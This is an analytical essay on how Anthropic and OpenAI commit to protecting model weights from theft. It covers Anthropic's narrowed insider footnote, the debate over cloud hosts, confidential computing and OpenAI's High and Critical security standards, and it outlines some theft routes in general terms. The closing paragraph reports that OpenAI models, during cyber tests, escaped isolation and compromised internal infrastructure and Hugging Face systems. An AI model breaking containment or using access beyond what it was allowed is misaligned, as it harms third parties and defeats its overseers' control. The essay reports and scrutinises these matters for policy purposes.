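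### Outsiders who use an insider's access

Greenblatt's most serious objection concerns outside criminals rather than disloyal employees. Anthropic still promises to be highly protected against organized cybercrime, but criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account or computer. "Hacking an insider and using their access is typical," Greenblatt wrote, and he doubted that Anthropic could keep its promise about cybercrime without meeting its earlier standard for insiders. Stein-Perlman made the same argument in August.

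The footnote excludes risk "from" a sophisticated insider, which could be read to include an employee hacked by criminals. On that reading, a common method of attack falls outside the standard, and the promise about criminals is much weaker. If the attack instead counts as coming from the criminals, it is in scope, and Anthropic has to stop an intruder who holds a real employee's permissions. Anthropic doesn't say which it means, though its list of attackers fits the second reading better.

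On that reading, the change saved Anthropic less work than it seems to, because it needs largely the same defenses against insiders and against intruders who use their accounts. An actual employee has some advantages over an intruder: she can touch her own security key when prompted, talk a colleague into approving a request, carry a drive out of the building, or wait months for a good moment. If the exclusion covers only actual insiders, Anthropic no longer has to defend against those advantages.

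The risk that a hacker takes over at least one account grows quickly with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account this way, and that these events are independent. The chance that all *n* people avoid this for a year is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does not is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 39% for 50 people and about 99% for 500.

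The 1% figure is only an illustration, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the real one. The table shows how the results change if the chance per person is ten times lower. The last column gives the chance that hackers take over at least two accounts in the same year.

| Yearly chance per person | People with access | At least one account | At least two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 39% | 9% |
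| 1% | 500 | 99% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 39% | 9% |

To keep the same level of risk, a company that gives access to ten times as many people must make each of them about ten times harder to hack. It therefore matters a lot whether Anthropic's footnote covers a few dozen employees or several hundred.

An intruder who takes over one employee's account still has to get past two-party control and the egress limits to steal a model. Some people with access to the relevant systems may also be unable to copy the weights, because their tools let them run a model without handling its files.

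The column for two accounts is closer to what an attacker needs under two-party control, but it is still a rough guide. It overstates the danger because one attacker would have to hold both accounts at the same time, and one account holder would have to be entitled to approve the other's request. It can also understate the danger, because a single malicious email campaign or flaw in office software can give an attacker several accounts at once, and an attacker with one account may not need another if a busy colleague approves requests without checking them.

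The later defenses can matter as much as the number of people. In another invented example, each exposed employee has a 1% chance per year of having their account taken over, and one takeover in 50 leads to theft. A company with 500 exposed employees would face a yearly theft risk of nearly 10%, and a company with 50 would face about 1%. If only one takeover in 1,000 led to theft, those risks would fall to about 0.5% and 0.05%. A company can therefore lose control of accounts every year and still keep its weights, provided that its other controls work.

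Greenblatt's argument establishes that, to support its promise about criminals, Anthropic would need to show that the weights stay safe when someone hostile is using an authorized employee's account. That is close to the test Anthropic had just removed from the footnote. The argument does not establish that a criminal gang could have stolen Opus 4.

Greenblatt pointed out that the change also weakens a check employees could make on Anthropic's security. Those who understand security can ask themselves how easily they could steal the weights. Under the old wording, an engineer with access who concluded that it would be easy had good reason to think Anthropic was falling short, and the policy let her report this anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The new wording excludes people like her, so she may be right about the weakness and still have nothing to report. Outsiders cannot run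 this check themselves, so they lose one of the few ways they might have learned of a problem.

The old standard may have been very burdensome to meet. To guard fully against its own researchers, a company might need a randomly chosen colleague to inspect the code and commands whenever one of them did anything unusual with the weights. It might also have to cut its offices and data centers off from the internet. These measures would slow research badly, and a company could reasonably decide that they were not worth it for a model like Opus 4. However, Anthropic did not give that reason. In the changelog, it wrote only that the protection was unwarranted.

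### Was Anthropic in breach before the change?

Under Anthropic's policy, the duty to meet ASL-3 begins before a model's release. Once the company finds it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it needs ASL-3 security, or equally strong temporary measures, even to store the model.

Greenblatt asked why Anthropic would change the old standard if its security had already met it. He suggested that the protections Anthropic had ready when it made its finding about Opus 4 might have satisfied the new footnote but not the old one, in which case the company might have been out of compliance until May 14. He called the change "quite suggestive" of this but did not claim to have proved it.

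The inference depends on when Anthropic formally decided that it could not rule out the threshold for Opus 4, and neither its changelog nor its update page gives that date. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, Anthropic chose during the model's development to build it to the higher tier. This suggests that, well before the release, the company expected to need ASL-3. But choosing to prepare the protections is not the same as making the formal finding that requires them, and Anthropic has said that it meant to have ASL-3 ready whether or not the model needed it.

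If the formal finding came before May 14, the old footnote applied at least briefly. If it came afterward, Anthropic had at most eight days to make the finding, approve the safeguards, inform its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and release the model. That is possible, especially if staff had drafted the reports in advance.

Greenblatt himself suggested several ways Anthropic might have stayed within its rules. It might have met the old requirement with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, such as deleting every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the policy changed. A late security assessment might have found a weakness that Anthropic then covered with temporary measures, though he thought relying on a last-minute assessment would be bad practice. Or the formal finding might really have come after May 14. He hoped it hadn't, because he thought delaying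 tests until the requirement had been weakened would be especially bad behavior, even if it broke no rule.

Another innocent possibility is that Anthropic believed its controls already mitigated "most" insider risk, as the old footnote required, and rewrote the text so that nobody could dispute this. It had done similar things before. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed several small failures. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. It resolved both problems by rewriting the policy and said it would clear up ambiguities earlier in future.

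That episode can support either side. Anthropic has admitted to minor breaches without being pressed, and the entries on its update page through May 2026 include no breach involving insiders. But when its conduct didn't match its rules in 2024, it resolved the mismatch partly by loosening the rules, for instance by extending the permitted interval between tests from three months to six.

Anthropic has mostly defended its amendments in public on procedural grounds. That week, in the dispute over its dropped promise to define ASL-4 in advance, its spokesperson told Obsolete that the company is "rigorous" in how it updates its commitments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change before it goes to the board. Anthropic also published the new footnote with its reasons and a marked-up copy, which Greenblatt appreciated. It is therefore a little unfair to say that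 Anthropic made the change "quietly", although the update page's description of it as a "minor revision" understates how much changed.

Under the procedure, the two executives must have proposed the edit before May 14, when the release of Opus 4 was close, so it was not a last-minute mistake. The same two executives decide whether Anthropic meets the standard.

Anthropic's policy also allows it to lower its protections if a competitor reaches a dangerous capability without comparable safeguards, but the company must then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and invest heavily in making the case for government regulation. Anthropic did not invoke this clause. It instead presented the change as a correction to its view of the threat, so it took on neither obligation.

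In a discussion of his post, Greenblatt said that people should by default think badly of a company that weakens a safety policy just as it comes into use, because outsiders then have no time to object. He accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes change a policy this late. A company often understands a risk better as the decision approaches, and it may find that it set the standard too high. A good explanation could overcome the presumption against the company, but Greenblatt noted that Anthropic had not explained the timing.

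The timing is the best evidence for his suspicion. Anthropic's stated reasons don't depend on anything that happened in the spring of 2025. The company could have made the same comparison between jailbreaks and theft in October 2024, when it first wrote the footnote, or in March 2025, when it revised the policy but left the footnote unchanged. By May, however, Anthropic was about to declare the standard met for the first time. Most likely, someone compared the actual controls with the text and found either a gap or too much room for argument. Anthropic therefore probably narrowed the scope so that it could say without qualification that it met the standard. This doesn't show that the weights of Opus 4 ever had less protection than the old policy required, because temporary measures may have filled any gap.

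A few facts would settle most of the dispute.

| Missing fact | Answer that would favor Anthropic | Answer that would favor Greenblatt's suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic formally found that Opus 4 might need ASL-3 | After May 14, or earlier with documented temporary measures | Before May 14, without such measures |
| How many employees had or could request access | A few dozen | A large share of the technical staff |
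| What prompted the edit | A review of threats that was already under way | An assessment that the controls failed the old test |
| Which footnote Anthropic judged its controls against | The old one, and they passed | Only the new one |

The number of employees bears mainly on how much the change weakened the standard, and the other three facts on whether Anthropic broke its policy. Anthropic could disclose all of them without describing a single control, so it would be hard to justify withholding them on security grounds. Greenblatt asked about some of them, including how many employees the new wording affects, what triggered the change, and why Anthropic believed it had remained in compliance. Neither the changelog nor the update page contains the answers.

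An outside reviewer might still establish some of them. Anthropic commits in the same policy to having a third party review, about once a year, whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer could check the dates of the finding and of any temporary measures. But the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would not have to determine whether an employee with access could have stolen the weights.

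## Does the standard cover the cloud companies that host the weights?

Many of the people who can get near the machines that run Claude work for Amazon, Google and Microsoft rather than Anthropic. These companies' data centers hold copies of the weights and use them to answer customers' requests. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them, and that Anthropic had promised more security than those companies provide.

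Habryka published the argument on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, and had sent Anthropic a version of it a month or two earlier. Stein-Perlman had raised the issue in public before that.

### The argument, premise by premise

In Habryka's scenario, a senior executive at a cloud company sends a team into one of the company's own data centers to steal Claude's weights. Habryka's argument has five premises.

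| | Premise | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ASL-3 Security Standard covers theft by corporate espionage teams | Documented: the policy lists them as in scope |
| 2 | No exclusion in the policy removes such teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Interpretation, which Anthropic staff dispute |
| 3 | Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centers run by these companies | Partly documented: Claude is available in many cloud regions, but Habryka infers that the sites take no special precautions |
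| 4 | An executive there could give a team physical access to the machines without Anthropic's knowledge | Guess |
| 5 | A competent team with physical access could extract the weights | Habryka's judgment, based partly on a paper Anthropic co-wrote |

If all five hold, an attacker that Anthropic lists as in scope could take the weights "without too much difficulty", and Anthropic is probably not meeting its own standard.

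Habryka's guess about physical access includes specific methods. He suggested that a team could make small changes to the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine from the one Anthropic expected. He doubted that Anthropic has camera feeds or tamper-proof entry logs for every machine that runs Claude. Even if it does, he thought it could hardly confirm that the machines are where the host claims they are. The team would also need only one weak site among many.

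Besides the exclusion of insiders, Habryka considered whether the cloud companies could fall under Anthropic's exception for about ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing and the skill to use zero-days. He argued that they don't, because the theft would need neither a state's backing nor a zero-day, and because a list that included them would have well over ten members. His point about numbers is reasonable, but his first argument is weak, because Anthropic defines the excluded groups by their capabilities, not by the method they use in a particular theft. Amazon, Google and Microsoft plausibly have both the resources and the skill. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion, that the model would add little to such a group's ability to do harm, also fits a large technology company better than a criminal gang. Nobody from Anthropic argued in the public exchange that this exception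 covers the cloud companies.

In a postscript, Habryka added that he understood Microsoft's data centers to be much less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and guessed that many attackers without a state's abilities could now get Claude's weights there. He was "really not confident" of this and offered no evidence beyond Microsoft's reputation.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, opened an account on the forum to answer. He wrote that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud, and that it had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. He agreed that an exception would have been a violation, but he would not discuss particular partnerships.

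Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even with a senior executive's support. He wrote that if so, Anthropic was in compliance, though he was skeptical of an assurance without evidence. Habryka said Clinton replied in a brief email that the May 2025 change to the footnote, which put sophisticated insiders out of scope, addressed the concern. Clinton also made some comments off the record.

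His public reply and his email can both be true if Anthropic applies the same standard everywhere and that standard excludes people with access. But the public reply would then be much less reassuring than it looked, because a standard with "no exceptions" for cloud companies could still exclude their executives.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, replied publicly that the scenario was out of scope, citing the same change to the footnote. He treated this as separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. He also found the scenario odd, because he did not think these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners with an executive's approval, or that executives would generally approve such a theft until AI is far more capable.

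### Would a cloud company try?

Habryka also thought an attempt unlikely. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of this kind of work, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the scandal that would likely follow to the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which was enormous but did happen.

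On Twitter, Habryka sketched a case in which Microsoft would profit from stealing Claude. He assumed that 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, that the theft would raise its chance of having it by ten percentage points, and that the chance of getting caught is below 10%. The theft would then be worth about 3% of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1). At a 10% chance of getting caught, Microsoft would break even if exposure cost it 30% of its value. At a 1% chance, it would profit even if exposure destroyed the company. The result depends heavily on the chance of getting caught, which Habryka assumed rather than estimated.

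Max Hodak objected to Habryka that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, and that executives who might go to prison do not just weigh the company's gains and losses. Habryka answered that executives under enough pressure sometimes commit felonies anyway, and that Volkswagen's had done so when the company had less to gain.

Hodak's and Karnofsky's doubts are good reasons not to worry much about the scenario, but they do less to show that Anthropic is keeping its promise. In its policy, Anthropic promises high protection against attempts by certain kinds of attackers, and it does not exclude those who seem unlikely to try. Habryka pointed out that a carmaker would have little use for Claude's weights, so a corporate spy who wants them probably works for another AI developer or a big technology company. Google is both, and it hosts Claude. Leaving such companies out of a promise about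 corporate espionage would exclude some of the most likely corporate thieves.

### Who counts as an insider?

Much of the exchange was about whether a Google executive counts as an "insider" with access. If she does, the footnote excludes her; otherwise, the promise about corporate espionage applies to her, even though her company hosts the weights.

The policy's wording favors Habryka's reading that "insider" means Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" in the list of attackers. The footnote doesn't define "insider", but in the changelog Anthropic calls the people it excluded "employees". The ASL-2 standard, in an appendix to the policy, puts the insider risk program under "Workforce" and covers vendors separately under "Supply chain".

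The clause on third-party environments also supports his view, though less clearly. It requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the ASL-3 criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment", where the safeguards may differ. The natural reading is that moving the weights to another company's building does not lower the standard. But the clause would still have a purpose on Karnofsky's reading, because Anthropic would have to show that criminals cannot break into Amazon's data centers even if Amazon's own staff were out of scope. The clause also requires only documentation, which Anthropic has not published.

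In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic says it requires partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, access based on job roles, audit logs, penetration tests, approval for access to model deployments, and "insider threat protections". The last item helps both sides, because it shows that Anthropic sometimes uses "insider" for people who work at a partner, as Karnofsky did, and that it expects some protection against them. However, none of these controls clearly stops Habryka's executive, because she may have authority over the partner's staff who operate them. The report mentions attacks on cloud providers as a route to Anthropic's weights, but it does not discuss a provider as the attacker.

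Karnofsky searched the web for "insider risk" and found a page from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that he thought supported something closer to his reading. He considers people with authorized access a natural category, whoever employs them, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons. A commenter then searched RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Anthropic's policy cites as guidance. One passage describes insider threats with the words "e.g., company employees", which implies that others can be insiders too, but nearly every other passage on the subject mentions only employees. The broad meaning is therefore respectable in the security field, but these sources don't establish that Anthropic intended it in a footnote to the words "internal employees".

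Karnofsky's other reason for the category applies less well to partners. He argued that guarding against people with access has limited benefits because the company already has a selfish interest in keeping that group small and vetted. Anthropic can do that with its own staff, but it does not hire Microsoft's technicians and cannot dismiss a Google executive.

Habryka said he had discussed the policy with five to fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and that none of those outside Anthropic shared Karnofsky's reading. He was about 75% confident that a neutral third party would side with him. He also argued that the broad reading leads to absurd results. If executives at other companies count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the head of a rival firm, with a request not to use them, and still comply with its policy. Karnofsky later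 replied that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident. That is surely true, but Habryka was asking what Anthropic had committed to prevent, not how it would react to a theft.

### From thousands of people to a few

The two men also disagreed about what "access" means. Habryka took the footnote's phrase "systems that process model weights" literally, which would mean that people who run a data center have access because they can physically reach those systems. He estimated that the exclusion covers 2,000 to 3,000 people if partners' staff count as insiders. He and the people he consulted had expected 50 to 100.

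Karnofsky answered that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, a far smaller group. He did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such access, and he expected fewer people to be covered outside the company than inside it, though he gave no figures. Habryka was surprised that anyone at the cloud companies had authorized access, because he had assumed that nobody there was allowed to look at the weights.

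Combining the two disputes gives four possible readings of the footnote. The table shows how each would apply to an executive who runs a data center.

| Who is an insider? | If "access" means access to the machines | If "access" means authorized access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own people | The executive is in scope | The executive is in scope |
| Anyone with trusted access, including partners' staff | The executive is out of scope | The executive is in scope, unless she has authorized access |

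The only reading that clearly excludes her combines Karnofsky's broad meaning of "insider" with the literal meaning of "access", which he said he did not intend. Habryka noticed this and replied that his original argument was "very relevant again".

In his last substantive reply, Karnofsky accepted much of this consequence. He wrote that he thought the attackers in scope included partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he added that this was not his decision and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

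Karnofsky began by calling the scenario out of scope. By the end, he and Habryka agreed that Anthropic had promised in its policy to stop most people with physical access to the machines, but they disagreed about whether it could. Habryka thought it unlikely, and he also worried about the people the promise still excluded. He estimated that there were hundreds of them with the opportunity and the motive, or perhaps only tens. He thought even tens would matter if they included the top executives, who have the strongest motive.

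### Can a host read the weights?

One commenter thought Habryka was confusing physical access to a machine with access to the data on it. The commenter cited Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed so that no Amazon employee, however senior, can access customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine this claim.

Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of success. He thought a "mildly sophisticated" team could read unencrypted weights from a typical rack of machines running Claude. The NCC Group review is the best public evidence against him, but it covers only one of the three hosts, and a system that keeps out administrators may not withstand a team that opens up the machine. Habryka, however, did not point to a demonstrated attack on the kind of machine Anthropic uses, and he described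 his view as a best guess after a few dozen hours of thought.

Encryption usually protects data in storage or on its way across a network. But to answer a request, a chip needs unencrypted weights to multiply by the user's input. Techniques for calculating with encrypted numbers are not yet practical for large AI models, so every server that answers requests has readable weights in its memory.

Confidential computing is a way to protect the weights on a cloud company's machines. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, appeared a month after the ASL-3 announcement and describes how this would work for AI models. The program that runs the model sits in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the machine whose memory even the operating system cannot read. Debugging tools, which could otherwise reveal what the program is doing, do not work inside it.

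The weights arrive encrypted, and the sealed program has to request the key from a separate service. The request includes a document, signed by the hardware, that identifies the code the program is running. If the code is the approved version, the service returns the key in a form that only the sealed program can open. An executive who copied the stored files would get data she could not read. If she loaded altered software to capture the weights, the check should fail and the service should withhold the key.

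How well confidential computing protects the weights from the host depends on how it is set up. Using the cloud company's own key service is most convenient, but the company could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights itself. The sealed area also has to include the specialized AI chips. If those chips don't support confidential computing, the weights travel to them unencrypted, an arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as not "airtight".

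Even a well-built confidential computing system leaves some risk. An attacker might read data that lingers in memory chips after the power is off, or infer secrets from a chip's physical behavior. Someone who obtained the hardware's signing key could forge the document that identifies the code. Confidential computing aims to make theft too difficult or expensive to be worthwhile, which would still be a large improvement on trusting a host not to look.

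Habryka cited the paper as a sign that the data centers Anthropic uses fall short of the paper's recommendations. He may be right, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not describe in it how Anthropic runs Claude. They note that all three cloud companies already sell confidential computing products that provide some of the necessary guarantees. They also link the technology to RAND's SL4 and SL5, for which RAND strongly recommends it. ASL-3 is closer to SL3, so Anthropic may never have meant it to protect the weights from the companies hosting them. If so, Anthropic's mistake was to promise protection against corporate espionage teams without exempting the hosts.

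In the abstract of a June 2026 keynote, Clinton (2026) wrote that AI models could give defenders a permanent advantage in cybersecurity, but that a leak of the weights would reverse that advantage "overnight". He argued for confidential computing, calling it "the control that protects the control". He did not say in the abstract whether Anthropic uses confidential computing on all the machines that run Claude.

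### Did Anthropic clarify the policy?

Habryka did not think Anthropic's choice of hosts was especially reckless, and he was not sure that good security at Anthropic would be good for the world. He suggested that weak security might discourage companies from racing to build models that others could steal, and might let governments find out what a secretive developer had built. He cared whether the policy meant anything, and he most wanted Anthropic to explicitly exempt major cloud companies. Failing that, he wanted it to replace the word "insider", or at least define it.

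Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the point. He also said he had come to doubt that the policy should go into so much detail, since it is hard to know in advance which measures will matter most. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decides what unintentionally ambiguous wording means, and Anthropic aims to clarify it in the next update. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky held those posts, and neither cited a ruling from the people who did.

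The next update was the complete rewrite of February 2026, and Anthropic had made three smaller revisions by the end of May. It describes each change on its policy updates page. In April, for instance, it clarified how it measures progress in AI research after readers pointed out an ambiguity. None of the descriptions mentions the meaning of "insider" or the status of partners' staff.

Mowshowitz read the rewrite as bringing insider threats back into scope. However, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still lists corporate espionage as in scope for its ASL-3 protections and sophisticated insiders as out of scope. Mowshowitz may have been describing a broader goal, or protection against basic insiders only. The two categories that Habryka and Karnofsky argued over were still in use nine months later. In the same risk report, Anthropic says its weights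 are getting harder to protect, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security is at "uneven" stages of maturity.

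## What did OpenAI claim for its High-capability models?

When OpenAI began treating its models as High capability in biology, in July 2025, it claimed to have dealt with the risk but did not say what kinds of thieves it could stop. Its High security standard doesn't list them either. Anthropic did list the attackers it meant to stop, which allowed critics to dispute whether a cloud executive was one of them.

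### The High security standard

OpenAI sets out the standard in less than two pages at the back of the second version of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025). The company was still applying that version's thresholds in August 2026.

A model can be rated High in three areas. It is rated High in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. It is rated High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated High in AI self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

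The three ratings require different safeguards against misuse and misbehavior but the same security standard. A model that is already High in biology therefore needs no better protection against theft when OpenAI also rates it High in cybersecurity. The AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls.

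The standard is a list of practices. Staff must log in from managed devices with more than one form of identification, and OpenAI must log and review their access. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. On-call staff must watch for intrusions around the clock, and OpenAI must patch known flaws, vet its suppliers and test its own systems by attacking them. OpenAI describes the examples in the appendix containing this list as illustrative, but it introduces the security practices with "We will require", so they are best read as binding.

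These practices would all hinder a thief, but the standard doesn't mention theft or model weights. The closest it comes is requiring OpenAI to study attacks relevant to "frontier AI model access or misuse". In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI explicitly promised security tailored to high-risk models "to prevent model exfiltration", meaning the copying of a model out of the company. Dropping those words may have changed nothing in practice, but it removed the stated goal that someone could have judged the practices against.

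The standard describes the attackers only as "external and internal adversaries". That covers everyone from amateurs to foreign intelligence services, as well as the employees with access whom Anthropic excluded, so on paper OpenAI's scope is wider than that of ASL-3. But OpenAI says only that its practices are "designed to protect against" these adversaries, without saying how well, whereas Anthropic promised a high degree of protection against the attackers it included.

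Stein-Perlman finds the standard's themes reasonable, but his main criticism is that they are so vague that it would be hard to tell whether a company meets the standard. For example, access to High models must be "strictly limited" and "may require additional approvals". A company where 30 people can copy the weights and one where 600 can might both call access strictly limited, though the second gives hackers 20 times as many accounts to target. Neither company would have to require a second person's approval.

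Vagueness also makes it hard to show that OpenAI has broken its standard. If a criminal gang stole one of its models, OpenAI could still argue that it had followed every practice on its list, whereas the theft of Claude's weights by the same gang would be strong evidence that Anthropic had not been highly protected against criminal gangs. An auditor can check how staff log in much more easily than whether a company is "highly protected", but listed practices have to be specific enough for a company to fail the check.

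OpenAI's method for misuse safeguards would also help with security. For each safeguard, the company must decide how to measure its effectiveness and set a minimum. OpenAI suggests several measures for misuse, such as how long it takes to block a newly discovered jailbreak. It calls the method for security "similar" but suggests no measures for it. It could, for example, record how many days a hired team of attackers needs to reach the weights, or how much data can leave its systems before an alarm goes off. OpenAI may track such figures in internal reports to its Safety Advisory Group, but the framework does not commit it to doing so.

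OpenAI promised more on audits than Anthropic did. Outside auditors must regularly check its controls, both against general standards and against the threats it has identified. The findings, repairs and key metrics must be "summarized publicly", whereas under Anthropic's policy such findings go to management. OpenAI did not say how often it would publish a summary or how detailed it would be, and Stein-Perlman was skeptical because he thought the company had ignored similar commitments before. Even a one-paragraph summary would be useful if it included who the testers were and whether they had reached the model weights.

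### "Sufficiently minimized"

ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 were the first models OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman reported that OpenAI claimed to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. He wrote that the company seemed to think it was meeting its High security standard but did not say so explicitly. He found that it said nothing substantive about security and did not indicate which attackers it believed it could stop.

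The phrase comes from the framework, which allows OpenAI to deploy a High model only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A claim to have minimized that risk combines judgments about how likely a thief is to get the weights and how likely the thief is to cause a catastrophe with them. A company could make the claim because its security is excellent, or because it thinks few thieves would want to build a weapon.

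The framework lists security controls as a separate requirement, so a High model needs controls that meet the standard even if OpenAI thinks a theft would probably do little harm. Readers would have learned more from an explicit statement that the standard was met than from the broad claim about risk, even though the standard is vague.

OpenAI was more forthcoming about misuse than about security. Stein-Perlman thought it had published a reasonable outline of its defenses against misuse and decent evidence that they were robust, though not a complete argument for safety. The need for secrecy about security justifies some of the difference, but two months before ChatGPT Agent came out, Anthropic had named the kinds of attackers it expected to stop.

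Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI's security was "slightly above SL2", the RAND level meant to stop opportunistic attempts by professional hackers. He thought models like these needed SL3. If he was right, OpenAI was not adequately protecting the weights from criminal syndicates or terrorist groups, even though it was concerned that the model might help such groups. He seems to have based this guess mostly on the themes in OpenAI's published documents, which sounded to him like SL2 or slightly better. Those documents may overstate or understate OpenAI's actual security.

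### The controls OpenAI has described since

OpenAI later gave a fuller account of its security in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers the protection of "unreleased model weights". That presumably means weights OpenAI has not published for download, which would include those of the models behind ChatGPT.

The company encrypts these weights in storage and in transit. It restricts access through measures such as requiring more than one person's approval, and it limits how quickly staff can access the weights through internal interfaces. It runs models in sandboxes, closed-off environments that restrict outgoing data by default. It also screens employees and contractors and monitors its systems for unusual behavior by insiders.

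| Subject | High standard, April 2025 | Controls described in 2026 | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | "external and internal adversaries" | No classes of attacker | Whom the controls should stop, and how reliably |
| Access | Strictly limited, with further approvals possible | Multi-party approval, detailed logs | How many people have access, and whether approval is always needed |
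| Copying | Layered defenses and separated networks | Rate limits, restricted outgoing data | The limits, and which systems are exempt |
| Insiders | Access according to job needs, with regular reviews | Screening, training, monitoring | Whether an employee with access could take the weights |
| Outside checks | Regular audits, with public summaries | SOC 2 Type II audits, ISO 27001 certification, attack tests | What the auditors and testers found |

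Several of these controls resemble RAND's main recommendations for SL3, which is some evidence that OpenAI was aiming higher than SL2 by 2026. The evidence is not strong, because OpenAI gives multi-party approval only as an example of its access controls, so the requirement may not cover every copy of the weights.

OpenAI's certificates add little because, like Anthropic's, they rest on general standards. The company aligns its security program with four international standards and reports certification under one of them, ISO 27001. Of the others, ISO 27017 covers cloud services, and ISO 27018 and ISO 27701 cover personal data.

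Penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, are better evidence if they target the weights. OpenAI reports using internal and external assessments, including penetration tests, but the document gives no results, even though OpenAI promised to summarize the findings.

### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

Concern about cybersecurity grew after the first biology ratings. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg in December that OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, and was setting up a council of experienced cyber defenders to work with its teams. By the following August, OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity.

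These ratings gave OpenAI reason to expect better-equipped thieves, though they did not change the security standard. A gang with a model that automates attacks can try more targets, and perhaps use methods it previously lacked the skill for. The standard requires OpenAI to update its threat models and controls as technology changes, so a company that met it in 2025 could fall short a year later without weakening its security.

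On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among the company's responses but doesn't specify what had improved. OpenAI already encrypted weights in storage and in transit, according to its governance framework. It may have strengthened the encryption, tightened control of the keys, or encrypted copies it had previously missed. Encrypting missed copies would matter most, since a thief needs only one readable copy.

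OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, is slightly more specific. A system card describes a developer's tests and safeguards for a model, and this one reports "increased security for Astra checkpoints, using encryption and enhanced access controls". Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model, so a company that protects only the final version leaves valuable copies exposed.

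OpenAI describes these measures in the card's overview and its section on internal use, but does not say in either place that they meet the High security standard or specify which attackers they should stop. The description is still more informative than the bare claim that risks are "sufficiently minimized", because it identifies an asset and two kinds of protection.

Under the framework, the Critical rating also meant that development must halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical security standard. In August, OpenAI halted some of the work, pausing activities with Astra that did not meet its new requirements. Some training and testing of Astra did meet them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended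 for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18.

Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends partly on whether a list of stricter controls counts as a Critical standard. Counting it as one would be generous, since the August announcements include no test of whether the controls are strong enough. But the framework does not require OpenAI to publish the standard, so OpenAI may have written a fuller one internally.

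OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the safety documentation OpenAI thought developers should prepare before continuing to train their most advanced models. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

### Keeping models in and thieves out

Much of what OpenAI published about security in the second half of 2026 concerned models escaping containment rather than outsiders breaking in. During internal cybersecurity tests, its models broke through the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests but had not told them to attack Hugging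 Face. Because the models started inside OpenAI's systems, the incident is weaker evidence of how well the company could keep out a criminal gang, but it does show that a capable attacker with a foothold could get further than OpenAI expected.

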